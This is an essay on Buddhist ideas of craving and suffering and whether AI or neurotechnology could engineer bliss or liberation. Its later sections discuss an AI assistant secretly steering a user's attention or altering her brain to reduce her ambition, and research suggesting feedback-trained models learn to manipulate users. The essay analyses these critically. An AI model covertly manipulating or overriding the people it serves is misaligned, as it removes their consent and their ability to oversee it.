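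On this theory, repeated use of a drug can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more and more sensitive to anything associated with it. The wanting grows whether or not the person likes the drug better, and it can last for years after they quit. They may not notice the wanting. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

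People with electrodes in their brains can be in a similar position. The psychiatrist Robert Heath's patient B-19 avidly pressed a button that stimulated his brain. His case became a famous example of artificial pleasure, but he expressed no delight in it, as the BBC's *The science of addiction* points out. Heath wondered whether B-19 was just bad at describing his feelings, which is possible. More recent patients, treated for depression with electrodes in a nearby region, mostly couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man in Cologne noticed no change when doctors switched it on, but he remarked that he had never seen the cathedral and ought to go, and he went the day after his operation.

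So stimulation can raise craving without raising pleasure, and someone who aimed at bliss could produce the craving that Buddhists think causes suffering. Berridge's wanting, like the brain scans of drug craving, covers only a small part of what Buddhists mean by craving. It is a pull toward some reward, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes it from ordinary desire, which involves knowing what one wants. But the Buddha would have recognized the woman with the dial, since he compared sensual pleasure to a leper's scratching, although the leper got some enjoyment from it and she may not have.

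Engineered bliss may still be possible, since some drugs increase liking. When researchers inject opioids into certain tiny "hotspots" in a rat's brain, its signs of enjoying sugar double. Berridge describes the system for liking as smaller and more fragile than the one for wanting, which would make it harder to target, but a skilled enough engineer might still succeed.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

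The British philosopher David Pearce thinks people should use biotechnology to eliminate physical and mental suffering from all sentient life. *The hedonistic imperative* (Pearce, 1995) proposed doing this in three stages: strengthen the dopamine system, then improve the working of serotonin, and finally use gene therapy to remove the genetic basis of suffering for good. Given what Berridge found, the first stage might have increased wanting without increasing liking. But Pearce's aim doesn't depend on dopamine, and someone could pursue it through whatever turns out to govern liking.

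Good fortune usually wears off because people's moods tend to drift back toward a personal average, or set point. A lottery winner, for example, may be about as cheerful as before within a few years. Pearce proposes raising the set point so that the well-being lasts, rather than having everyone turn up their pleasure on demand. Moods would still rise and fall, but between good and wonderful, in what he calls "gradients of bliss".

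The gradients are meant to guide behavior as pain does now. Suppose a cook's mood is normally +9 on a scale where 0 is neutral. She touches a hot pan, drops to +6, and snatches her hand away because +9 was better. She burns herself no more often than anyone else, and she still prefers her daughter's company to a stranger's. This answers the objection that a mind without suffering couldn't tell good from bad, but only if a drop from +9 to +6 moves her hand as fast as a drop to −6 would. Nobody knows whether it would, because nobody has built such a mind.

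In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), Pearce contrasts his plan to raise people's hedonic set points with converting all matter into "utilitronium", a hypothetical substance that feels uniform, intense bliss. He says utilitronium appeals to almost no one, partly because the bliss wouldn't seem to be their own. A person with a higher set point would keep most of her values, memories and preferences.

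People have objected to relieving pain before. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that Zurich once banned anesthesia on the ground that God had intended pain as a punishment, and that an obstetrics professor in Philadelphia thought labor pains were good for women. Pearce expects future generations to find the case for emotional pain just as quaint. The comparison is a reason to hesitate before calling suffering useful, especially someone else's. But it is limited, because a patient wakes from anesthesia with the rest of her mind unchanged.

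By Doctor and colleagues' definition of stress, the cook would have dukkha, since at +6 she is three points short of where she wants to be. In the Buddhist sense, it depends on how she reacts to the drop. If she *demands* to be at +9, she could fret about a +6 much as the bus driver fretted about a twinge, and guard her good moods as King Bhaddiya guarded his treasure. But fretting is unpleasant, and Pearce's engineers would have removed her capacity for it. She might then cling to her moods and enjoy the clinging. Buddhists have no ready name for this, because they have always assumed that clinging hurts.

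### The experience machine

The best-known argument against living for pleasant feelings comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain, and you wouldn't know that none of it was happening. Nozick thought people would have three reasons to refuse. They want to do things and not just feel as though they had; they want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not; and they want contact with a reality that nobody designed for them.

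Most people say they would refuse to enter the machine, as Lukeprog notes in the LessWrong post *Most people say they wouldn't choose the pleasure machine*. Their answers may partly reflect a dislike of change. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all their lives. In the simplest version of his scenario, nearly half wanted to stay.

Nozick's argument works better against the tank than against Pearce's proposal. In the life Pearce proposes, the cook is really cooking, her daughter really exists, and she can find out that a friend has lied to her, though the discovery won't hurt much. Anyone who objects to her life has to say that some things *ought* to hurt. Many people do think so, and would worry about a mother who was only slightly less blissful than usual at her child's funeral.

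A Buddhist might share Nozick's third reason, since the path depends on seeing things as they are. The second is harder to accept for someone who thinks the self is just a convenient name. None of the three reasons is about suffering. Nozick argued that people care about other things, so anyone who refuses the tank for his reasons has already given up the view that only suffering matters.

### The teachers the Buddha left

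The Buddha knew of something close to engineered bliss, though it took years of practice to reach. Indian meditators had learned to enter absorptions, states of deep concentration that are intensely pleasant at first and then very calm. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *The Discourse about the Noble Search*, the Buddha recalls studying under Āḷāra Kālāma, who taught a state called the sphere of nothingness. He soon reached it, and Āḷāra offered to share the leadership of the community with him, but he left. Under another teacher, Uddaka Rāmaputta, he reached an even subtler state, in which the meditator neither perceives nor quite fails to perceive, and he left again.

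The Buddha complained that these meditative states led only to rebirth in a matching heaven, not that they were unpleasant or fake. According to the commentators, beings in the sphere of nothingness live for 60,000 aeons, then die and return to a lower world.

He then tried the opposite for some years, starving himself until he could feel his backbone through his belly. In the *Greater Discourse to Saccaka* he describes what changed his mind. He remembered sitting in the shade of a rose-apple tree as a boy, while his father worked nearby, and slipping into a happy absorption. He asked himself why he should be afraid of a pleasure that had nothing to do with sensual desire, decided he shouldn't be, and ate some rice. On the night of his awakening he went through the absorptions again. He says that in each one the pleasant feeling arose but did not take over his mind.

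The Buddha left his teachers because the meditative states they taught were temporary and did not remove craving or ignorance, not because the states were pleasant. A person could emerge from the sphere of nothingness and still become angry.

### Pleasant because nothing is felt

In *Unbinding*, Sāriputta, the disciple who distinguished three kinds of dukkha, tells a group of monks that nirvana is pleasant. One of them, Udāyin, asks how it can be pleasant if nothing is felt there. Sāriputta answers that the absence of feeling is itself what is pleasant.

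He explains by going through the absorptions in ascending order. A meditator in the first has left sensual pleasure behind, and if thoughts of it come back, they afflict him as pain would afflict a healthy person. In the second, he has left deliberate thinking behind, and its return afflicts him in the same way. In the third, he is afflicted by the return of rapture, which had made the first absorption attractive. Each state is more pleasant than the one below it but contains a disturbance that the next one lacks. At the final stage, perception and feeling stop, so no disturbance is left.

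Pearce wants to intensify good feelings, while Sāriputta treats even rapture as a disturbance. If Sāriputta is right, a machine that kept someone in rapture for forty years would be keeping her in a mild affliction that she had never had the chance to notice. One can doubt this, because a person who finds music tiring after an hour of silence has learned only that she prefers silence at the moment, not that music was always unpleasant.

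Sāriputta equates the highest pleasure with feeling nothing, but his explanation doesn't make general anesthesia a shortcut to it. In his last step, the meditator also *sees with discernment*, which ends the mental defilements that keep him in the cycle of rebirth. An unconscious patient has no such insight, so her defilements remain when she wakes.

In Buddhist cosmology, some gods resemble that patient. They have no perception and exist for ages without a thought or a feeling. In the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, the Buddha explains that such a god falls from its heaven as soon as a perception arises in it. After being reborn as a human, it may take up meditation, remember back to that perception but no further, and conclude that it came into being out of nothing. Buddhists regard these gods as unfortunate, even though they would score zero on any scale of distress for longer than the Earth has existed.

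### Suffering as a spur

Gods who enjoy themselves also see no reason to practice. In Access to Insight's *Upanisa Sutta*, the Buddha extends the familiar chain that runs from ignorance through craving to suffering. Suffering is the supporting condition for faith, meaning enough trust in the teaching to try it. Faith supports joy, followed by rapture, tranquility, happiness, concentration, seeing things as they are, disenchantment, dispassion and finally liberation. On this account, someone who had never suffered would have no reason to start practicing. But the Buddha also makes concentration depend on happiness, so suffering alone isn't enough to reach liberation.

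Abhayagiri's *References*, an index to talks by the monks of a Californian monastery, records a listener's question about this: what if things are pleasant but we're heading in the wrong direction? The index cites the leper and a discourse in which the Buddha says that a sensible person should agree to be struck with spears three hundred times a day for a hundred years, if at the end they would understand the four noble truths.

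Accepting a hundred years of spears in exchange for insight makes sense only if one otherwise faces an endless series of lives. Someone with only one life would endure the spears for a short period of insight. The argument that suffering is valuable because it makes people look for a way out of it depends on rebirth in the same way. Once there is no suffering left to escape, people no longer need that motivation, and it would make no sense to create suffering in order to provide it.

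In the *Upanisa Sutta*, the Buddha describes how suffering can lead people to the path, but he doesn't recommend hurting them to get them there. An AI that took the discourse as an instruction could do something worse than wireheading. For example, it might leave a bus driver's trapped nerve untreated in the hope that eleven years of pain would bring her to a monastery.

### A bliss with nothing wrong with it

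So far the Buddhist case against bliss has relied on the fact that it ends, on the craving it feeds, or on what happens after death. Suppose none of these applies. The driver accepts an implant at 50, and from then until she dies in her sleep at 90, everything she feels is pleasant. She doesn't cling to it, and there is no rebirth.

The driver has no ordinary pain. She also avoids the suffering of change, because her pleasure lasts as long as she lives. As for conditioned suffering, a traditional Buddhist would say that anything with causes must eventually fail, and would refuse to suppose otherwise. That is a fair claim about physical things, but the implant only has to last forty years. And by the Buddha's own account, dukkha ends when craving does. If the driver really has no craving, it's hard to see what suffering she could have left.

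The best Buddhist reply is that the case is impossible. Craving grows out of ignorance, so a device that left her ignorance in place could at most make her craving dormant, like the seeds Asaṅga describes. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how minds work, and an engineer could find an exception. The reply is also slightly weakened by the fact that seeds that stay dormant until she dies do her no harm.

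What else could a Buddhist hold against the implant? One answer is that she is deluded. She may still believe in a permanent self that owns all this bliss. Buddhists usually object to ignorance because it leads to suffering, and here it doesn't. They could say that seeing the truth is good in itself, and many would. Flanagan (2014), in *Buddhism and the Scientific Image*, notes that Buddhists disapprove of false views and disapprove even more of encouraging them. But the philosopher Owen Flanagan raises this as a difficulty for meditation. Perhaps meditators become less selfish because they see that there is no self, or perhaps the practice merely alters their minds so that it *seems* as if there is none. He thinks the second more likely. If he is right, a meditator and the driver have both become happier through a change in consciousness that may be misleading, and she had the quicker procedure.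 (Whether a device could supply real insight along with the bliss is a separate matter.)

Another answer is that she depends on a machine. This is a serious objection to any real implant, because if the device failed, she could suffer again. A device with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a one in three chance of failing within forty years, and someone who hadn't had even a headache since she was 50 would then be helpless. A liberated person is supposed to be safe from this, but she still depends on a working brain, and a stroke could presumably take away what thirty years of practice gave her. The two therefore differ in reliability, and better engineering could reduce that difference.

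The third answer is about compassion. The woman with the dial neglected her family, and if the driver spent forty years smiling at the ceiling, her sister would also have lost her. This objection still concerns suffering, but the sister's rather than the driver's. It counts against handing out implants a few at a time, and it has less force against Pearce's cook, who keeps her affections. It also weakens as implants spread. Once every person and animal had one, nobody would be left to feel compassion for, which is more or less what the bodhisattva vowed to bring about. A Buddhist who still felt that something was missing would have to say that compassion is worth having even when no one needs it.

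Flanagan thinks a naturalized Buddhism shouldn't rank happiness above meaning, purpose and relationships. That gives a Buddhist good reason to refuse the implant. An AI whose only goal was to reduce dukkha would not have that reason, and it would have strong reason to install the implant if it could build one.

Engineering might also produce the wrong kind of bliss, since bliss without craving looks the same from the outside, and perhaps from the inside, as bliss with craving that is always satisfied. As with the driver's back, the test would be how the person responds to a loss, in this case a week with the device switched off. The woman with the dial faced such a loss several times, when someone agreed to keep the stimulator from her, and each time she demanded it back.

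## Could a machine bring about liberation itself?

An AI that aimed at liberation would have to remove a person's craving instead of giving her pleasure. No existing device can do this, though a few may help people meditate. Whether a much better device could succeed depends on what liberation is and whether a person has to reach it through her own effort.

Metzinger briefly considers the possibility alongside his anti-natalist AI. In what he calls "Scenario 2", a benevolent superintelligence guides people into "a selfless form of choiceless awareness", perhaps by changing how their brains work. This might help because, on his account, the smallest unit of conscious suffering is a moment in which someone has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. People who still felt the pain of a needle but no longer took it to be happening to *them* would have fewer such moments. Metzinger expects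 humanity would probably go to war with this AI too. Nobody would die in Scenario 2, but someone who identifies strongly with her self might see losing it as a kind of death.

### Why Buddhists might welcome the help

Baker thinks Buddhists should support human enhancement in principle, provided it has no harmful side effects, since they don't believe in a sacred human essence that technology could violate and are pragmatic about ending suffering. He says they should endorse brain stimulation during meditation if it helped people see more quickly that there is no self. In *Buddhism Has Always Been Posthuman*, Tormen (2023) agrees that Buddhism is open to enhancement, and hopes its account of suffering will lead supporters of enhancement to focus on root causes.

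James Hughes (2012), in *Using Neurotechnologies to Develop Virtues*, expects drugs to remain a temporary aid to practice, but thinks that devices which "constantly monitor and direct our thoughts and behavior" could eventually work faster and more reliably than religious practice. Some people worry that compassion produced by a drug wouldn't be authentic, but Hughes replies that Buddhists deny there is an authentic self, so a medicated person is no less authentic than anyone else. He would judge the treatment by whether she copes better with her life and makes spiritual progress. He compares someone who is compassionate only while taking a drug to a diabetic who depends on insulin.

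This is a good answer to the worry about authenticity, at least for a Buddhist, but it doesn't show that the device would produce wisdom. Insulin treats diabetes without curing it. Similarly, if a device had to steer a woman away from envy every time she began to feel it, she would still have the tendency to envy, which Asaṅga would call a seed of suffering. Baker's example is more modest and more convincing, because the device helps the meditator see something that she may remember after it is switched off.

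### Scans of deep meditation

To produce liberation directly, designers would need to know how a liberated person's brain differs from other people's. So far, neuroscientists have mostly studied temporary states. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 meditators with about 20,500 hours of practice on average as they moved through eight absorptions, the same kind of states that the Buddha learned from his teachers. For comparison, the meditators also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the past week.

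During absorption, activity became less synchronized within small areas at the front of the brain, which people use for planning and verbal thought, and more synchronized within visual and other sensory areas. The overall pattern resembled those found in earlier studies of attention, and was unlike those for fear, stress and loss. This is only indirect evidence of less suffering, since each brain region does many jobs. Yang and colleagues suggest that ultrasound or magnetic stimulation might help patients reach such states. But even a perfect imitation of these states wouldn't remove craving. The Buddha left his teacher Āḷāra Kālāma because the absorption he learned there had the same limit.

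Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, studied something closer to Sāriputta's final stage, in which perception and feeling stop. Three men with at least 9,000, 15,000 and 35,000 hours of practice each meditated in the scanner for three 15-minute sessions. They reported no experience during the state, and said that they typically came out of it with great clarity and a lasting peace. Visual areas again became more synchronized, while several regions involved in emotion, memory and motivation became less so. But one man entered the state by a different method, and some of his brain changes went in the opposite direction. Three participants are too few to show which pattern a designer should copy.

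The study recorded what happened in the men's brains while experience stopped, but not whether they gained the insight Sāriputta described or had less craving a year later.

### Ultrasound and equanimity

A group at the University of Arizona is trying to help meditators with focused ultrasound, which alters activity in a small part of the brain by sending sound waves through the skull. Their main target is the posterior cingulate cortex, a region active when people daydream or think about themselves. The meditation teacher Shinzen Young, who helps lead the work, describes it in the Buddhist magazine Tricycle as "democratizing enlightenment". He thinks people are already all right underneath and suffer because they keep grasping. If so, a device would only have to help them stop grasping.

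In *Transcranial focused ultrasound to the posterior cingulate cortex modulates default mode network* (2024), Lord, Sanguinetti and colleagues gave 15 students five minutes of intermittent ultrasound and another 15 a fake version with the device unplugged. In the first group, activity in brain regions involved in self-related thought became less closely coordinated. Mindfulness scores rose by about 9 points in that group and about 5 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A direct comparison of the groups' brain connectivity also found no significant difference.

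The students who received real ultrasound agreed more strongly that they had "lost all sense of ego", but this was one of 21 statements, and testing that many should produce about one such result by chance. These students also reported less energy than before, so it would be worth checking whether the treatment produces some of the indifference that Buddhaghosa warned about. Any effects were gone within about an hour.

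Later studies are more encouraging but still small. *Facilitating Mindfulness Training with Ultrasonic Neuromodulation* (Lord, Lord and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Baker's example, with a randomized trial of 24 beginners on a two-week mindfulness course. In those who received active ultrasound, two brain networks became more separate, as they typically are in experienced meditators. This separation predicted greater acceptance and more voluntary practice. If ultrasound leads people to practice more, some of the benefit could outlast the treatment.

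*Enhancing Meditative Development with Transcranial Focused Ultrasound* (Ehmann, Lord and colleagues, 2025) studied 28 experienced meditators on a ten-day silent retreat. They reported more equanimity on the days they received stimulation, though their expectations could explain some of that. *Facilitating Meditation with Focused Ultrasound Neuromodulation* compared three targets in ten experienced meditators. They reported deeper meditation than with fake stimulation when the ultrasound was aimed at the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, but not clearly when it was aimed at the posterior cingulate. Researchers may therefore not yet agree on which part of the brain to target.

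Young doesn't claim that ultrasound replaces enlightenment. According to Tricycle, he and the neuroscientist Jay Sanguinetti hope to combine it with an AI app that teaches meditation and have people available as a "safety net". Some experienced meditators told Sanguinetti that the treatment was like a week of retreat, though he accepts that a placebo effect may have contributed.

### When practice makes people suffer

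A device that sped up insight might also bring on its difficulties sooner. Theravāda texts describe a series of stages that a meditator passes through as she watches experiences arise and vanish. *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* lists fear, misery, disgust and a desire for deliverance, in that order, before equanimity. Several teachers quoted in *Progress or Pathology?* see terror as an inevitable part of the path, but some add that distinguishing it from ordinary fear takes discernment.

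Unpleasant experiences are common among meditators generally. *The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation* gives estimates of 31% to 58%, and about 9% find it harder to function. The aim of a liberating machine would be to speed up insight. In *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators*, people who practiced only insight-type meditation were more likely to report particularly unpleasant experiences than people who practiced only other types, such as attention to the breath or lovingkindness.

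Surveys like these can't show that meditation caused the bad experiences people reported. *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied 396 distressed adults who used a meditation app. Some of them listened to the lessons but skipped the guided meditations. About 10% of all participants reported bad experiences that they blamed on meditating, and the rate was similar among those who skipped the meditations.

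That is reassuring about apps, but less so about retreats. *Psychosis Triggered by Intensive Meditation* (Galvao de Oliveira, 2025) describes a 31-year-old woman who began to see people's faces turn demonic three days into a seven-day retreat. She had experienced a drug-induced psychosis six years earlier and might have become ill anyway. *I was trying to save the world* reports on 33 Western meditators who had developed delusion-like ideas. Eight left a retreat or had to leave, four were hospitalized, and sixteen continued to meditate.

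A system that minimized day-to-day distress would interrupt a meditator whenever she became afraid, and might keep her from the equanimity her teachers expect to follow. If it instead treated fear as progress, it could encourage the woman on the retreat to carry on. To choose correctly, it would need to know the person well. When in doubt, it should probably interrupt the practice, because the meditator can resume later.

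### A drug that reduces craving

Medicines already reduce some cravings without the person having to learn anything. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, imitates a gut hormone called GLP-1 and makes people less hungry. Many who take it say they no longer think about food all day. Early research suggests it may also reduce craving for alcohol.

Suppose the anxious patient who stopped for cake after her blood test starts taking semaglutide and no longer craves cake when she drives past the bakery. If she used to spend her evenings fighting the urge to eat, the drug has also relieved some real suffering. But she still dreads needles, and she has to inject the drug once a week. She hasn't learned another way to escape painful feeling, either. She may even become more attached to her appearance as people compliment it. If she stops taking the drug, her appetite will probably come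 back.

A Buddhist could fairly conclude that the drug has reduced one craving and left ignorance and attachment unchanged. But the drug's effect also challenges the view that craving grows out of ignorance. On that view, one might expect a person who loses interest in cake to start craving something else. If the drug also reduces cravings for alcohol, some cravings may depend more on a shared brain mechanism than on what people believe about themselves.

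A Buddhist can reply that appetite ratings don't measure the demand that things go one's way. Researchers could test whether semaglutide changes that demand by observing how people taking it respond to a disappointment unrelated to food. They should also check for a loss of wholesome desire, because a stronger drug that weakened every motive might take away a nurse's wish to help her patient.

### "No one can purify another"

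The idea that a machine could liberate people conflicts with an old Buddhist teaching. Verse 165 of the *Dhammapada*, a collection of verses attributed to the Buddha, teaches that people become pure or impure through their own actions and that no one can purify another.

In the *Gaṇakamoggallāna Sutta*, an accountant named Moggallāna asks the Buddha why some of his students reach nirvana and others don't, when they all have the same guide. The Buddha asks him to imagine giving two travelers the same directions to the city of Rājagaha. One takes a wrong road and the other arrives safely. Moggallāna says he can't do anything about that because he only shows the way, and the Buddha answers that the same is true of him.

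This was true of teaching in ancient India. The Buddha could talk to people and set an example, but he couldn't change their brains directly. Today, Moggallāna's travelers could take a taxi, and a passenger who slept for the whole journey would still arrive in Rājagaha. If being liberated is like being in a city, the verse describes a limit of the methods available at the time, which technology might remove.

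The comparison fails if liberation includes knowing the way. In his first sermon the Buddha tells his followers to understand suffering fully, and nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. No technology will change that, but it could still help someone understand, just as a surgeon can remove a patient's cataracts so that she sees for herself. Teachers also help to cause their students' understanding, or the Buddha's 45 years of teaching would have had little point. If a device steadied a meditator's attention until she noticed her anger passing, she would still be the one who noticed it.

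A harder case is a machine that replaces practice entirely. Suppose an AI rewires a woman's brain while she sleeps, until it works exactly like the brain of someone liberated after thirty years of practice. Whether she agreed to this is a separate question. If the mind depends entirely on the brain, she will wake up with the same understanding and the same freedom from craving. A naturalized Buddhist would then have to call her liberated, or explain why her history matters when her mind is no different. Traditional Buddhists can more easily explain why she might not be liberated, because they think her mind existed before this brain did and carries the effects of actions in earlier lives, which the AI may not have changed.

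An exact copy would also give her memories of retreats she never attended, so she would have false beliefs about her own life. If the AI left those memories out, she wouldn't know how she had reached her insight, and she might find it hard to guide anyone else to it.

It might be easier for an AI to give people a calm conviction that there is no self than an understanding of why. The difference probably wouldn't show up on a nonattachment questionnaire, but it might show in how someone responds to a serious loss years later.

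An AI could take on the Buddha's more modest role of teaching the path much sooner. It could give instructions, answer questions about practice and notice when someone was making a mistake, without knowing what a liberated brain looks like. Some people would ignore it, as some of the Buddha's students ignored him. The Buddha accepted that, but an AI that had to minimize craving would have a reason not to accept it.

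## May an AI change what people want in order to reduce craving?

An AI may help someone crave less if she has agreed to it and can see what it is doing, but it shouldn't do so secretly or against her will. Her agreement doesn't settle every case, though, because she may judge the change differently after it has happened.

### Four ways to lower a craving

Suppose a surgeon of 44 longs to be head of her department. She looks up a former classmate who already runs one, and she lies awake whenever somebody else wins a prize. An AI assistant handles her email, calendar and news. It could try to lower her craving for status in four ways:

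- *Withholding its object.* The assistant blocks the classmate's page and deletes an invitation to an awards dinner.
- *Offering a teaching.* It points out that she has looked up the classmate eleven times since Monday, asks how long the pleasure of her last promotion lasted, and explains how Buddhists think craving works.
- *Steering her attention.* Without telling her, it moves news about colleagues to the bottom of her feed, books dinners with friends who never discuss work, and responds more warmly when she mentions her cello than when she mentions her rank.
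- *Altering her brain.* It arranges a drug or an implant that weakens her interest in rank.

Paternalism means interfering with people, without their consent, for their own good, so whether an intervention is paternalistic depends on more than its method. If the surgeon asked the assistant to block the page, it is only doing what she told it to. If it deletes the invitation on its own initiative, that is paternalism, even if she would have had a miserable evening. A teaching isn't paternalistic as long as she can tell the assistant to stop, but it becomes paternalistic if the assistant won't open her email until she has listened.

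Secretly steering her is always paternalistic, because she can't agree to something she doesn't know about. Altering her brain with her consent would be like other elective treatment, though perhaps harder to undo. Altering it without her consent would be the worst of the four, since it might also remove her wish to object.

An AI that had to minimize craving would probably favor steering a person's attention or altering her brain, because she can ignore a teaching, and if the AI keeps her from attending an awards dinner, she may think about nothing else.

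### When preferences are what changes

The usual test for whether an AI is treating someone well is whether it respects her preferences. This works when she wants a train ticket, but it gives no clear answer when the AI can change what she wants.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. In another version, the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up truly content with eating badly, though the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

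Developers usually represent what a person wants as a fixed reward function, which scores each thing the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the function change. A person's total score over $H$ steps is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the AI does, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $R_{\theta}$ is the score she would give in that state. Since the AI's actions can change $\theta$, someone has to decide which $\theta$ does the scoring.

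The choice can determine whether steering the surgeon rates better or worse than doing nothing. Suppose the assistant steers her for three months, and the first month is enough to change what she wants. She would score each month of steering at −100 before the change and +100 after it. Both before and after, she would score a month in which the assistant does nothing at 0.

| Whose preferences do the scoring | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total |
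|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the time | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Those she had before | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Those she has afterward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

The scores of −100 and 100 come from an example in which an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Most people would say that the earlier Bob should decide. But the same scores could apply to a drinker who resists treatment and is later grateful for it, and many people would then side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that we may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which self should judge.

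### Before, after or on reflection?

Letting a person's later self judge the change gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate, because it can turn the person into someone who approves of what it did. Carroll and colleagues think chatbots are usually trained in nearly this way, since people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. That would help explain why models trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate users.

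Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at the time is also risky. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would be easier to please on average, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always have a reason to change her. Planning only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can still choose something like clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later.

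Judging by a person's earlier preferences also has problems. If the surgeon had mellowed by 60, an assistant that served her ambitions from age 44 would try to revive them. This approach can also change a person in a way he comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

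One could ask instead what the surgeon would want on reflection, if she were calmer and better informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Buddhist version of this test, Jake Davis's proposal that ethical truths are the judgments on which everyone with a sufficiently clear and calm mind would agree. But people who have trained for years to let go of craving will probably approve of letting go of it, while retired department heads might advise the surgeon to try harder, so the choice of judges largely decides the answer.

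The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider lets an AI act only if every self the person could become would like the result at least as much as the result of doing nothing. The surgeon's ambitious self and her contented self would both be glad of more sleep, so the assistant could suggest that she put her phone away at midnight, but it couldn't weaken her ambition. Taken strictly, the rule might even forbid an honest teaching, because the teaching might weaken her ambition and her ambitious self would not want that.

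Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or often leaves the AI doing nothing. They also acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's wishes about *how* their preferences change. For example, the surgeon might be happy to lose her ambition after thinking about it, but furious if a rearranged news feed caused the same change.

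### Sour grapes

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. If the fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, he has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, a desire that has adjusted to what is available.

In a preface to a later edition, Richard Holton points out that if satisfying desires were all that mattered, changing the fox's desire would be just as good as giving him the grapes. An AI that measured only the gap between what he wants and what he has would rate the two outcomes the same. But it seems clear that the fox would be better off with the grapes. If people could adapt to anything, aiming to satisfy them would give no guidance, because they would end up satisfied whatever anyone did.

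Holton also distinguishes the fox, whose desire changes without his knowing why, from a Buddhist, who may *want* her desires to fit the world and work deliberately to change them. Elster calls this deliberate change character planning.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain why this difference matters. People form many desires unconsciously, including the desire for food, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. According to Colburn, *covert* influence does threaten it. An influence is covert if it can explain what someone wants only as long as she doesn't know about it. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice cream during a film, so that people come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste.

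This suggests testing whether the assistant's method would still work if it told the surgeon what it was doing. A teaching would, because the assistant has nothing to hide. If it praised her cello playing to make her care less about rank, the praise would probably lose its effect once she knew its purpose. But the test doesn't rule out altering her brain, since an implant could work whether or not she knew about it. Her protection against that is the right to refuse.

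Elster's work also suggests the best argument for secrecy. He thinks people can plan their own characters only so far, because some states elude anyone who tries to reach them. An insomniac who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake. The surgeon might likewise try to stop caring about status, then check every hour whether she still cares. Secret help could avoid this problem, but so could an open agreement. She could let the assistant rearrange her feed for a month without announcing each change, then read a list of what it did. People who join drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo.

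### Resignation or renunciation?

Now suppose the surgeon's hospital has passed her over three times and has never let a woman run a department. If the assistant persuades her to stop wanting the post, she will sleep better, but the hospital's treatment of women will not change. Changing what one surgeon wants is also much easier than changing how a hospital promotes people, so a system that minimized craving would usually try that first.

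Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers dismiss adaptive preferences entirely, but that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen are among their critics. Sen worries that people who have gone without for a long time learn to expect little, so their contentment can hide how badly off they are.

Asking people to reflect doesn't always reveal the problem. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to stop having such disobedient wishes. If she thinks it over, she may side with obedience. Colburn suggests she might have acquired the ideal of obedience because her society left so little room for independent women. Her reluctance may be a better guide to what she would choose freely.

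Chosen renunciation is different. King Bhaddiya gave up a throne he could have kept, and was happier as a monk. One could test for this by asking whether the surgeon would turn down the post if the hospital offered it to her. If she would gladly accept it, she has only resigned herself to not getting it. This test is rough, since a dying patient can make peace with a death she would gladly escape, without being like the fox. The obedient wife might also pass the test by turning down a freedom that would do her good.

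The surgeon can object to injustice without lying awake over it. Buddhists distinguish craving from a wholesome desire to act, so she could let go of the demand that she be promoted and still apply again. The assistant could help her file a complaint and also help her stop rehearsing it at night. But it matters who supplies the assistant, because a hospital might prefer a calm surgeon to one who complains.

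### What Buddhist texts allow

Buddhists have little reason to judge how well people's lives are going by whether their preferences are met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the Buddhist view of desire makes it implausible to attribute to Buddhists the theory that well-being consists in getting what one wants. But someone can think the surgeon wants the wrong things and still think she should be the one to change what she wants.

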